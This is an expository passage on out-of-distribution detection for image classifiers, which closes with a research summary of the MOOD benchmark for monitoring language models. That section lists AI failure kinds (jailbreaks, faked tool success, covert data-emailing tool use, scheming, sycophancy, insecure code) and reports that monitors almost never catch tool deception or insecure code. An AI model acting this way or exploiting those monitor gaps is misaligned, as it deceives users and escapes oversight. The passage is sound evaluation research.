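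To test for it, they hid a random quarter of the classes in three datasets and used them as the unknown ones. The classes were seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes. Known and unknown images therefore came from the same source and differed only in what defined the classes. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | Expressions | Cars | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
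| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Rotation task, nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion model that fills in masked areas | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, best version for cars and dishes | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

For faces, the regions that most influenced SimCLR's representation didn't include the eyebrows or the mouth, so angry and happy images of the same person could end up close together in that representation.

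CLIPN, a detector built on CLIP, received no labelled images from these datasets. It did well on cars and dishes because the image captions in its pretraining data named many of both. The captions matched facial expressions poorly. Some images with "angry" in the caption showed no face, and one showed a fist.

Yang, Yu and Desell found that label-free detection with SimCLR still did well on images very different from the training data, and reasonably well on hidden CIFAR classes, which look less alike. They accept label-free detection where only very different inputs are likely, or where confusing two classes does no harm, as when a system only has to detect whether a patient has any disease.

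The theorem implies that any compressed representation loses the information needed to distinguish some labels, but it doesn't identify which labels those are for a particular network. A supervised network may also discard information that isn't needed to predict the known labels. Either could lose information about an unlisted moth's feathery antennae.

### Has the network lost the information, or does the score miss it?

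*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tries to measure how much of the failure comes from the representation. It fits a linear classifier to the representations of both known and unknown images. A real detector couldn't be trained this way because the unknown images wouldn't be available. The paper counts this "oracle" classifier's errors as irreducible for any score that uses the same representation. That is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear boundary might separate images that a linear one can't. Still, with the largest version of DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a set of difficult ImageNet-like images.

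The rest of the gap exists because the detector can't pick out information that is present. A Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, and most directions don't help detect a given unknown class. Keeping only the most useful ones raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet networks. But finding those directions required the unknown images, and the best directions for one unknown set made detection worse on others.

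Confidence can be low for a known class and high for an unknown one. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes classifiers less confident. In the paper's comparison of these photographs with images of unlisted classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. Pictures of striped textures received about the same confidence as ordinary images, and the scores detected them no better than chance.

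Some researchers propose measuring how uncertain the network's weights are, rather than how uncertain the label is. This can help a great deal when data are scarce. In Raina and Schmah's digit experiment, averaging the predictions of 500 plausible networks raised the entropy score's average AUROC from 79% to 96%. The paper's objection is that this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, while an unknown class remains just as unknown. In its own example, adding ordinary data to the training set made detection worse.

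Balachandran (2026) independently found the same gap on text and documents as well as images in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. In 19 settings, a linear classifier given the labels separated known from unknown inputs with an AUROC of 87% to 100%. No detector fitted only to known inputs closed the gap.

The critique has a partial answer for large models that match images with text. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) assembled 655 images of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. SigLIP 2, a model of this type, detected 28% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate when given only the names of the known classes. When the researchers added the correct names of the unknown classes and flagged images that matched those names better than the known ones, the detection rate rose to 94%. The model's representation already had the information needed for detection, which the detector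 could use once it was given the right names.

In practice nobody has those names, but a designer can guess them. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class, which produced about 19,600 names, and the detection rate reached 49%. Dictionary names chosen for being unlike the known classes gave 31%. This weakens the critique's claim that a representation must lose the information that distinguishes an unknown class, but supports its other claim, that a detector needs some information about the unknown classes.

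Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's results suggest that ordinary data can help choose directions. When they kept only the main directions of variation in the training data, the Mahalanobis distance improved in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, but it still didn't reach the group of best scores.

The critique recommends estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this estimate again requires an assumption about the unknown inputs. Using distance in a learned representation requires assuming that unknown classes will differ from known ones in ways the network has learned to represent. Nothing guarantees this, but the same objection applies to any method that uses only ordinary data, so it isn't a reason to prefer another of them.

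### How benchmarks mislead

Only tests can show how often the assumption holds, and many tests have flaws that make detectors look better or worse than they are.

Some test images labelled "unknown" show known classes. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 3.1 million industrial images, gives examples from the standard ImageNet tests. The unknown class "hayfield" overlaps with the known class "hay", and pictures of the sky contain aeroplanes. Bitterwolf and colleagues, cited by Balachandran, found that more than half of the images in some widely used sets contained objects from known classes. A detector is penalised for correctly accepting such an image. Bitterwolf and colleagues released a hand-checked set, NINCO, as a replacement.

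The opposite mistake is to use a class from the training data as the unknown one. Balachandran noticed this when a detector for scanned documents scored an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. The unknown class was memos, which the network had seen in training, so the detector ranked them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

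A classifier with access to the labels can reveal the mistake without retraining. It separates a leaked class from the rest almost perfectly, because the network learned to separate that class, while ordinary detectors do badly. This check caught 18 of 20 leaks that Balachandran planted and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It also flagged one of 24 standard dataset pairs, but Balachandran considers that pair difficult rather than leaked, so the mistake is probably rare in established benchmarks.

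Rozumnyi and colleagues found their unknown images in ImageNet. Other researchers had re-examined its 50,000 validation images and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any class. Two annotators checked each of these, and a third reviewed disagreements. They found that 962 showed a listed class and 980 were unclear, which left the 655 unknown images. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

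The new set was much harder than the old ones. With one strong network, EVA02-L, and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best of 21 detectors on each test set detected 99% of a set of unlisted plants, 83% of NINCO and 35% of the new set. These figures are optimistic, because picking the best detector for each set requires knowing which images are unknown. The new set probably exaggerates the difficulty of a typical unknown class, since people had already mistaken every image in it for a member of a listed class. But its images come from the same collection as the known ones, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a different source, as it might with a separate dataset.

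A further problem is that large pretrained models may have trained on images similar to the "unknown" ones. *ICONIC-444* warns that this inflates results, and CLIPN's success with cars is an example. Prior exposure is legitimate if the system in use will meet the same things, since a detector that has learned about foxes from the web is better at detecting foxes. But results obtained this way give little evidence of how the detector would handle a moth that nobody has photographed or named. Yang, Kar and colleagues tried to rule out prior exposure as the explanation for their filter's results by testing it on colon tissue against chest X-rays, which they believe DINOv2 hadn't encountered. The filter still separated them almost perfectly.

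Researchers also disagree about what should count as new. Many benchmarks treat every image from a second dataset as out-of-distribution, so a detector can score well by picking up differences in resolution or style. *Semantically coherent* detection uses the class of an image instead of its source, so if cats are a known class, a picture of a cat from another dataset still counts as known. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a detector trained against a separate dataset tends to learn the low-level differences between the two datasets, and then does poorly on images from a third.

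This definition requires deciding where one class ends and the next begins. Of the 655 images that Rozumnyi and colleagues kept, 358 show a close relative of the original label, such as a different breed of dog or another species of the same genus. ImageNet lists many dog breeds separately, so a picture of an unlisted breed counts as showing an unknown class. If ImageNet had a single class for all dogs, the picture would belong to that class and the detector should accept it.

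## How much do unlabelled or example outliers help?

Guaranteeing detection from ordinary inputs alone requires assumptions that those inputs can't confirm. But the insect trap's new photographs provide further evidence, because some show unlisted species. The photographs are unlabelled, so the designer doesn't know which ones do. The designer can also gather example outliers, such as pictures of spiders and leaves, and train the detector to flag them.

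### Recovering the detection rate by subtraction

Liu and colleagues use a *clean* sample, which contains only known classes, and an unlabelled *mixture*, a share $\alpha$ of which comes from unknown classes. The designer must know $\alpha$ or an upper bound on it, perhaps from earlier surveys or from checking some photographs by hand.

Take any score and a threshold $\tau$. Let $A(\tau)$ be the false-alarm rate, $D(\tau)$ the detection rate and $M(\tau)$ the share of the mixture that scores above $\tau$. Since the mixture consists of known and unknown inputs,

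$$M(\tau) = (1-\alpha)A(\tau) + \alpha D(\tau), \qquad\text{so}\qquad D(\tau) = \frac{M(\tau) - (1-\alpha)A(\tau)}{\alpha}.$$

The designer can measure $A$ on the clean sample and $M$ on the mixture, and the formula then gives $D$ without any labelled outliers. Suppose 10% of the trap's new photographs show unlisted species, and 5% of the clean photographs and 14% of the new ones score above the threshold. The listed species account for $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ of the 14 percentage points. The other 9.5 points must come from the unlisted species, which make up 10% of the new photographs, so the detection rate is $9.5/10 = 95\%$.

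The algorithm repeats this calculation at every observed score and picks the highest threshold whose estimated detection rate still meets the target, which minimizes false alarms.

Dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 photographs in each sample, the 9.5 points have a standard error of about 1.3 points, which becomes 13 points in the detection rate. If only 1% of the insects were unlisted, the standard error would be about 100 points and the estimate would be worthless. Liu and colleagues prove that the detection rate falls short of its target by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if each sample has more than

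$$n = \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

inputs. The proof uses an inequality that limits the error in $A$ and $M$ at all thresholds at once, which matters because the algorithm picks the threshold after looking at the data. For a target of 95%, a shortfall of at most 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 315,000 inputs in each sample when $\alpha$ is 10%, and about 35 million when it is 1%.

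Much smaller samples worked in their simulations. They drew nine measurements per input and shifted three or four of them for the outliers. The score came from an Isolation Forest, which rates an input as stranger the fewer random splits it takes to separate it from the rest. The target was 95%, and the figures are averages over 100 runs:

| Outlier share | Inputs in each sample | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False-alarm rate at the ideal threshold |
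|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 71.0% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 91.8% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 93.4% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 95.1% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

For the third row, the theorem would have required about 157,000 inputs to guarantee what 1,000 achieved. On six standard datasets, with some classes treated as unknown, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, depending mainly on how well the score separated the classes. The detection rate was close to 95% on the three datasets with the most data.

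### When the share or the score is wrong

In the worked example, the true outlier share is 10% and the true detection rate 95%. A designer who assumes a different share gets a different answer from the same photographs:

| Assumed outlier share | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|
| 9% | 105% |
| 9.5% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 12% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |

Overstating the share is safer than understating it, because the designer then underestimates the detection rate, lowers the threshold and catches more unlisted insects than the target requires. This holds as long as unlisted insects don't tend to score lower than listed ones. But overstating the share can also cause many more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated it by 0.2 to 1 percentage point, the detection rate rose by 1 to 5 points and the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

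Understating it breaks the guarantee. A designer who assumed 9.5% would raise the threshold until the estimated rate fell to 95%, but the true rate would then be about 90%.

The photographs set a lower limit on the share of unlisted insects. The detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so the share must be at least about 9.5%. The photographs set no upper limit, because unlisted insects that score like listed ones cannot be detected from these counts. For example, a share of 50% with a detection rate of 23% would also put 14% of the mixture above the threshold. Liu and colleagues leave estimating a tight, guaranteed upper bound as an open problem.

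The guarantee still holds when the score is weak, but the detector flags more of the listed insects by mistake. With a random score, it must flag 95% of all inputs to catch 95% of the unlisted insects.

The subtraction also assumes that the listed insects follow the same distribution in both samples. Suppose one odd-looking listed beetle becomes more common over the summer, raising the false-alarm rate in use from 5% to 6%, while the rate in the clean sample is still 5%. If 14% of the mixture exceeds the threshold, the true detection rate is $(14 - 5.4)/10$, or 86%, but the designer still calculates 95%, which is nine points too high.

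Finally, the guarantee covers only outliers from the same distribution as those in the mixture. It still holds if their share changes later, but it does not cover a species that first arrives next year. Liu and colleagues add that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose new outliers at will.

### Training on wild data

The subtraction only sets a threshold, so a weak score remains weak. Several methods use the mixture, called *wild data*, to improve the score itself. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called SAL, which first picks out likely outliers and then trains a second classifier to tell them from the labelled images. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) presents SAL as part of a larger programme.

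To find them, SAL starts with an ordinary classifier of the known classes. For each wild image $i$ it takes the label that the classifier predicts and computes the gradient $g_i$, a list of numbers showing how the training loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It subtracts the average gradient $\bar g$ of the labelled images, and finds the direction in which the wild gradients extend furthest overall:

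$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1} \sum_i \langle u,\, g_i - \bar g\rangle^2, \qquad \text{score}_i = \langle v,\, g_i - \bar g\rangle^2.$$

Suppose 900 ordinary images have gradients about 1 unit from the average, in scattered directions, and 100 outliers have gradients 5 units away, all in the same direction. The outliers contribute $100 \times 25 = 2{,}500$ to the sum along that direction, and the ordinary images at most 900, so $v$ points roughly towards the outliers. If the outliers were spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions, they would contribute only 250 along each. SAL therefore seems best suited to outliers of one kind, which is what its main tests contained.

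Wild images are candidate outliers if they score above a threshold, such as one that 95% of the labelled images score below. Du and colleagues prove that few images fall on the wrong side of the threshold if there is enough data, some classifier does well on the known classes, and the wild data differ enough from the ordinary data. When half the wild images were outliers, the required difference was 0.71 on their scale, and they measured 2.49.

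This calculation leaves out a term for the classifier's error, because networks with more weights than training examples can bring that error close to zero. But other terms in the bounds are small only when the examples far outnumber the weights. So the theorem explains why the method can work but gives no usable error rate for a large network.

With CIFAR-100 as the known data and textures as 10% of the wild images, the filter missed 30% of the outliers and wrongly selected 3.7% of the ordinary images. Out of 1,000 wild images, it would therefore select 70 outliers and 33 ordinary images. When outliers made up only 5% of the wild images, nearly half of the selected images were ordinary, yet the final detector was about as good, so it seems to tolerate a lot of contamination.

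*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) replaces the filter with one based on medians, which a minority of extreme values can't move far. It takes the median of each gradient coordinate over the wild images and measures the distance from the resulting vector to $\bar g$. It then removes the images whose removal would shrink this distance most, and repeats until removing more makes little difference.

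Medix's theorems assume that each gradient coordinate has tails no heavier than a bell curve's, and that the outliers' average gradient is far from that of ordinary images. Even with unlimited data, the bound on the share of ordinary images wrongly removed is $\pi/(1-\pi)$, and the bound on the share of outliers left in is at least $(1-\pi)/(2\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the outlier share. In the main experiments $\pi$ was 50%, so the first bound is 100% and the second is at least 50%. When $\pi$ is 10%, the first is 11% and the second is at least 450%. Both bounds can be below 100%, and therefore informative, only when $\pi$ is between a third and a half. They also apply to an ideal filter that knows how many ordinary images there are, which the actual algorithm only approximates. The case for Medix therefore depends on its experiments.

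### Wild data from the wrong place

With CIFAR-100 as the known data and a false-alarm rate of 5%, SAL missed 1.9% of unfamiliar images on average over five test sets. WOODS, an earlier method that also trains on wild data, missed 7.8%, and the best detector trained on labelled images alone missed 42.8%. In a similar test by Abbas and colleagues, with more outliers in the wild data, Medix missed 5.4% and WOODS missed 6.7%. That test did not include SAL.

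In these tests, the wild outliers came from the same collection as the test outliers. A detector that would have to recognise house numbers had already trained on a mixture containing house numbers. Both groups also ran tests in which the wild outliers came from a large set of random web images instead. The table gives miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Known classes and test images | Method | Wild outliers from the test collection | Wild outliers from random web images | Best detector without wild data |
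|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of five test sets | SAL | 0.7% | 7.5% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | Medix | 0.2% | 41.3% | 21.4% |

The comparison is imperfect, because training differed somewhat between experiments and the detectors without wild data had twice as many labelled images. Still, when the wild outliers came from elsewhere, SAL lost most of its advantage and Medix did worse than a detector trained without outliers. Wild data seem to help mainly with the unknown classes they contain. They are therefore useful at a camera trap where the same unlisted species keep appearing, but probably help little with a species that has not yet appeared there.

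Unknown classes that resemble the known ones are hard to detect even when the wild data include them. Du and colleagues treated half of the CIFAR-100 classes as known and used the other half as the outliers in both the wild data and the test set. SAL missed 30% of the unknown images, and WOODS missed 41%.

The usual model of wild data includes only ordinary inputs and unknown classes, so it leaves out known classes in new settings, such as a moth of a known species photographed in the rain. Du describes later work that adds a third component for such inputs, so that the classifier can learn to classify them while the detector learns to reject new classes.

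### Abstaining on arbitrary test inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser (2020) drop the assumption that future outliers will resemble past ones. Their learner gets labelled examples from a distribution $P$ and the unlabelled test inputs, which may come from any distribution or from an adversary. It may abstain on any input. The main assumption is that some rule in a candidate set of VC dimension $d$ labels every training and test input correctly.

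The learner fits a classifier $h$ to the labelled examples, then searches for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on all of them but disagrees on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again among the remaining inputs. When the search fails, $h$ must agree with the true rule on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the test batch, apart from the inputs already rejected, because the true rule also agrees with $h$ on the labelled examples.

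The same procedure limits false alarms. Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. The region rejected in a round contains no labelled example, and by standard VC theory such a region has a probability under $P$ of roughly $(d \ln n)/n$, ignoring constants. The total is at most about $(d \ln n)/(n\varepsilon)$, which equals $\varepsilon$ when

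$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{d \ln n}{n}}.$$

For $d = 10$ and 100,000 labelled examples, $\varepsilon$ is about 3.4%. Ordinary PAC learning with the same data would give an error of about 0.1%.

This method can be used for detection if the candidate rules sort inputs into "listed" and "unlisted". In the earlier wing-length example, every unlisted moth had the same length $y$, which no algorithm could find from listed moths alone. If 40 of 1,000 new moths have exactly that length, the rule "all lengths except $y$ are listed" fits the training data and disagrees with "all lengths are listed" on 4% of the batch. With $\varepsilon$ at 3.4%, the learner therefore abstains on those 40 moths. If only ten moths had that length, it would accept all ten and still meet the guarantee. Like the guarantees for unseen labels, this one helps little when new species are rare.

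The rejection rate can be high on test inputs that don't come from $P$. It exceeds $\varepsilon$ by at most the total variation distance between $P$ and the test distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the trap moves to a site where every photograph looks different, this distance is 100% and the learner may reject everything, including listed moths that it would have named correctly. A more flexible candidate set makes the main assumption more likely to hold, but it also contains more rules that disagree about unfamiliar inputs, which leads to more rejections.

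Searching for the disagreeing candidate can also take too much computation. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replace that step with a learner that only has to avoid one kind of error, and prove the two problems are equivalent. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow the learner to reject the whole test batch. It must accept a batch whose inputs follow the training distribution, and its classifier must do well on any batch it accepts. This makes efficient algorithms possible for some simple classes of rules, but a biologist could have a whole week's photographs rejected because of one change at the site.

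### Training on chosen examples

A designer who can't wait for wild data can collect outliers in advance. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained a classifier on its known classes as usual, and also trained it to spread its probability evenly over those classes for a large set of other images. A ten-species classifier would learn to give each species 10% when shown a spider.

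The objection is that training with outliers determines the detector's boundary only where the examples are. Suppose the listed moths have wings of 20 to 40 mm, and all the example outliers have wings longer than 60 mm. A detector that flags wings over 50 mm makes no mistakes in training, so training does not move the limit closer to 40 mm or teach the detector to flag an unlisted moth with 10 mm wings. Du similarly objects that outliers collected in advance may not match the unknown classes met in use.

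*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) tries to tighten the boundary by choosing harder examples. Before each pass through the training data, it draws 400,000 images from a large web collection and ranks them from most to least ordinary using the current detector. It skips the most ordinary images, because the collection contains near-copies of the known classes, and trains on the next 100,000. It skips 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 200,000 for CIFAR-100. It also makes tiny changes to some of the chosen outliers, designed to make the detector score them as ordinary.

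The table shows miss rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%, averaged over six test collections. In the attacked versions, an adversary slightly changed the pixels to fool the detector.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 50.5% | 100% | 78.1% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 100% |
| ATOM without choosing hard examples | 2.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% | 70.3% |
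| ATOM | 1.7% | 20.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |

Training with example outliers helped detect outliers from six test collections that were not used in training. However, the training collection was a sample of 80 million web images, which very probably included scenes, textures and numbers like those in the tests. On CIFAR-10, random examples were nearly enough for unaltered images. Choosing hard examples made a much bigger difference on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes leave less room for error. Similarly, for models that match images with text, guessed names helped much more when they were closely related to the known classes.

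Chen, Li and colleagues also prove that good example outliers reduce the number of ordinary examples needed. In their model, ordinary inputs form a round bell-shaped cloud, and any unknown class lies mostly outside a ball around it. With 10,000 measurements per input and a particular margin between the cloud and the unknown classes, the number of ordinary examples needed falls from about 1,000 to about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof requires some of the example outliers to surround the cloud on every side. The objection about wing lengths doesn't apply when they do, but a designer who doesn't know how unlisted moths differ from listed ones can't tell whether a collection of outliers meets this requirement.

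The choice of outlier collection also matters. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, ATOM's miss rate on unaltered images fell from 32.3% to 15.5% when the example outliers came from a reduced version of ImageNet instead of the web images. The ATOM paper concludes that the method doesn't depend on one particular collection. That is true of its advantage over other methods but not of its miss rate, and finding out which collection was better required the test outliers.

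## Do these detectors catch language-model failures that nobody foresaw?

Companies that offer language models to the public often run a *guard model* beside them, a classifier that reads each conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. Like the insect classifier, it learns from labeled examples. Its training data contain the kinds of misconduct that the developers thought of, but the worrying kind may be one they didn't think of. The guard model must still label a new kind of misconduct safe or unsafe, and nothing in its training makes "unsafe" more likely.

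The monitored model raises the same problem. In the talk of October 2025, Aaronson said that alignment, the task of making AI systems act as intended, can be seen as a problem of OOD generalisation. Any model that a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing, so the important question is whether it will also behave well on prompts unlike the tested ones.

### A benchmark with some failures held back

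Commercial guard models are hard to test on unforeseen failures because they have already been trained on vast collections of known ones. A researcher would have to discover several new kinds of failure, and developers would soon train the next generation of models on them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on restricted data that excluded seven known kinds of failure. Their benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

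The guard models learned from 85,164 labelled conversations. The prompts came from a public collection of requests to AI assistants. A language model wrote the replies, following instructions about how harmful to be, and another model scored the harm. The test sets contain these failures:

| Failure | Conversations | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 583 | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised, for example in a cipher |
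| Missing tools | 1,458 | Pretends that a nonexistent tool exists, or reports success after an error |
| Hidden tool use | 1,488 | Uses a tool without telling the user, for example to email the user's data to someone |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | Writes code with security holes |
| Scheming | 1,006 | Plans in its private reasoning to harm the user without being caught |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully |
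| Controlling | 1,499 | Steers the user towards harmful actions |

In the first four rows the prompts themselves differ from the training data. In the last three, ordinary prompts receive unfamiliar replies.

To check whether the failures had leaked into the training data, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the data for each failure's defining property. In the guard models' training set, it found a match in at most 1.4% of conversations for five of the seven failures, 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling replies. They attribute most of the matches to the language model's mistakes. The guard models also caught controlling replies more often than any other failure, so a little leakage may have helped there.

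Each monitor's threshold is the score that 1% of safe, ordinary conversations exceed. The benchmark has 2,160 such conversations, so about 22 of them determine the threshold.

Feng and colleagues tried four kinds of OOD detector. An *ensemble* takes the highest score from five guard models trained in the same way. This is meant to catch unfamiliar conversations on which the models disagree, since one high score is enough to flag them. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is under a language model. They fine-tuned a model to predict safe training conversations word by word, then averaged its perplexity over each new conversation. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the guard model's representation of a conversation is from those of safe training conversations. For the fourth detector, they trained a model to follow general instructions and asked it how certain it was that a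 conversation complied with a set of written rules.

The detectors other than the ensemble add their score to the guard model's:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x).$$

A large $\lambda$ gives more weight to unfamiliarity, which can push known misconduct below the threshold. Feng and colleagues therefore chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not lower the detection rate on known kinds of unsafe conversation. They did not use any of the seven withheld failures to choose it.

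### Results by type of failure

These are the detection rates for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters:

| Failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreak | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
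| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's main result is a rise in average detection from 39% to 45%. (The second figure is 45.7% in the main results and 44.8% elsewhere in the paper.) That average includes the known kinds of misconduct, which every version caught about 91% of the time. For the seven withheld failures alone, the average rises from 31% to 39%.

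The results also varied by type of failure. The detectors improved the monitor on jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling replies, which the guard model already caught fairly often. The guard model almost never caught deception about tools or insecure code, and combining it with the detectors did not change that.

Perplexity fails on tool deception because it averages surprise over the whole conversation, and the deception may make only a few words surprising. In one conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns a short error message, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready. Each sentence is ordinary on its own, but the last contradicts the error message. If five words in a 300-word conversation are ten times as surprising as usual, the average rises by only 15%, whereas a flattering reply contains surprising words throughout.

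Feng and colleagues examined the Mahalanobis distance by plotting representations from a guard model built on Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba. Ordinary conversations lay mostly along a single line running from safe to unsafe. Adding the distance score to the guard model increased detection most, in relative terms, for the failures furthest from that line. However, the relative increase overstates the improvement. Detection of insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, which is an infinite relative increase, but about 97 in 100 cases were still missed.

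As with image classifiers, training had collapsed distinctions that did not matter for the training labels. Computing the distance in the original Gemma model, before guard training, didn't recover them. The average was at most 40.0%, compared with 44.8% for the guard model's own representation.

The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model, at 37.1%, because its five members gave highly correlated scores. Adding the instruction-following model's uncertainty raised the average to 41.2%.

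### Bigger monitors or more examples?

Feng and colleagues state that a small guard model with OOD detection outperforms a guard model 20 times larger without it. This is narrowly true for Qwen2.5, where a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model combined with perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 36.7%, and a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone averaged 36.0%. It is false for Gemma, where the smallest guard model with both detectors averaged 34.8%, and the largest guard model alone, about 13 times its size, averaged 40.4%. A weaker claim holds for Gemma, since the 9-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors beat the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone.

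More varied training data might make OOD detection unnecessary. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B guard models on the original data plus six of the seven failures, then measured how often the models detected the seventh. Detection rose from 37% to 82% for scheming and from 3% to 41% for hidden tool use, but reached only 2% for insecure code. The average over the seven failures was 52%, compared with 39% for the OOD detectors.

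Some of that gain comes from similarity between the failures, because a guard model trained on one kind of tool deception is better prepared for the other. Feng and colleagues tried to separate this effect by training six guard models, each on one additional failure, and counting a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. For most failures, this did about as well as one model trained on all six, and they conclude that diversity helps only with some failures. But the comparison favours the six separate models, because each may raise false alarms on a different 1% of ordinary conversations, for a total of up to 6%. Diversity may therefore help more than the comparison suggests. Detection is still needed, because developers can train a guard model only on failures they have thought of.

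### Harmless novelty

To measure how often a monitor flags a safe conversation just because it is unfamiliar, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They left the thresholds at the levels that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary safe conversations.

| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Average detection rate | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
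| With instruction-following model's uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis-distance monitor flagged nearly every Swahili conversation. This was correct for an OOD detector, since its training data contained practically no Swahili. But a company that installed it would in effect have blocked or reported every Swahili speaker.

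Adding twenty safe examples to the detector's reference data removed most of these alarms without lowering the detection rate. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily handle harmless novelty once someone has checked it. Twenty examples were enough for one language, but each new language, format or hobby may need its own. The added examples also make harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar to the detector, which leaves the guard model to catch them. The guard model raised no false alarms in Swahili, but this could mean either that it handles Swahili well or that it labels everything in Swahili safe, and only testing it on harmful Swahili conversations could show which.

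### What a 45% detection rate means in use

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 100 of them involve an unforeseen kind of misconduct. A monitor with a 45% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 45 of those 100 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 220 would be a real case.

As with the insect trap, the monitor is more likely to catch something that happens repeatedly. If each case has a 45% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the monitor has a 99.7% chance of flagging at least one of ten. Missing more than half of the cases is therefore tolerable when the misconduct recurs and the developers only need to learn that it exists, but not when a single case does the damage.

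The 45% is an average, and with both detectors, detection rates for individual kinds of failure ranged from under 1% to 90%. Developers don't know in advance which kind they will meet. The monitor catches insecure code only 0.6% of the time, so ten cases give about a 6% chance of at least one flag.

Lowering the false-alarm rate would reduce the reviewers' work but remove most of the benefit. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the guard model caught 33.7% alone and 35.5% when combined with both detectors, a gain of less than two percentage points. At 2%, the gain was six points, and the Mahalanobis distance on its own added twelve.

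The guard models' own training left out MOOD's failures, but Gemma and Qwen had earlier been trained on a large part of the internet, including plenty of flattery and insecure code. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly in later training, so withholding examples at that stage imitates a failure nobody foresaw. The low detection rates support this argument, since the earlier training did not teach the guard model to flag insecure code. Still, the models had some exposure to all seven failures, which people had already described, and a failure without any precedent could be harder to detect.

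### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

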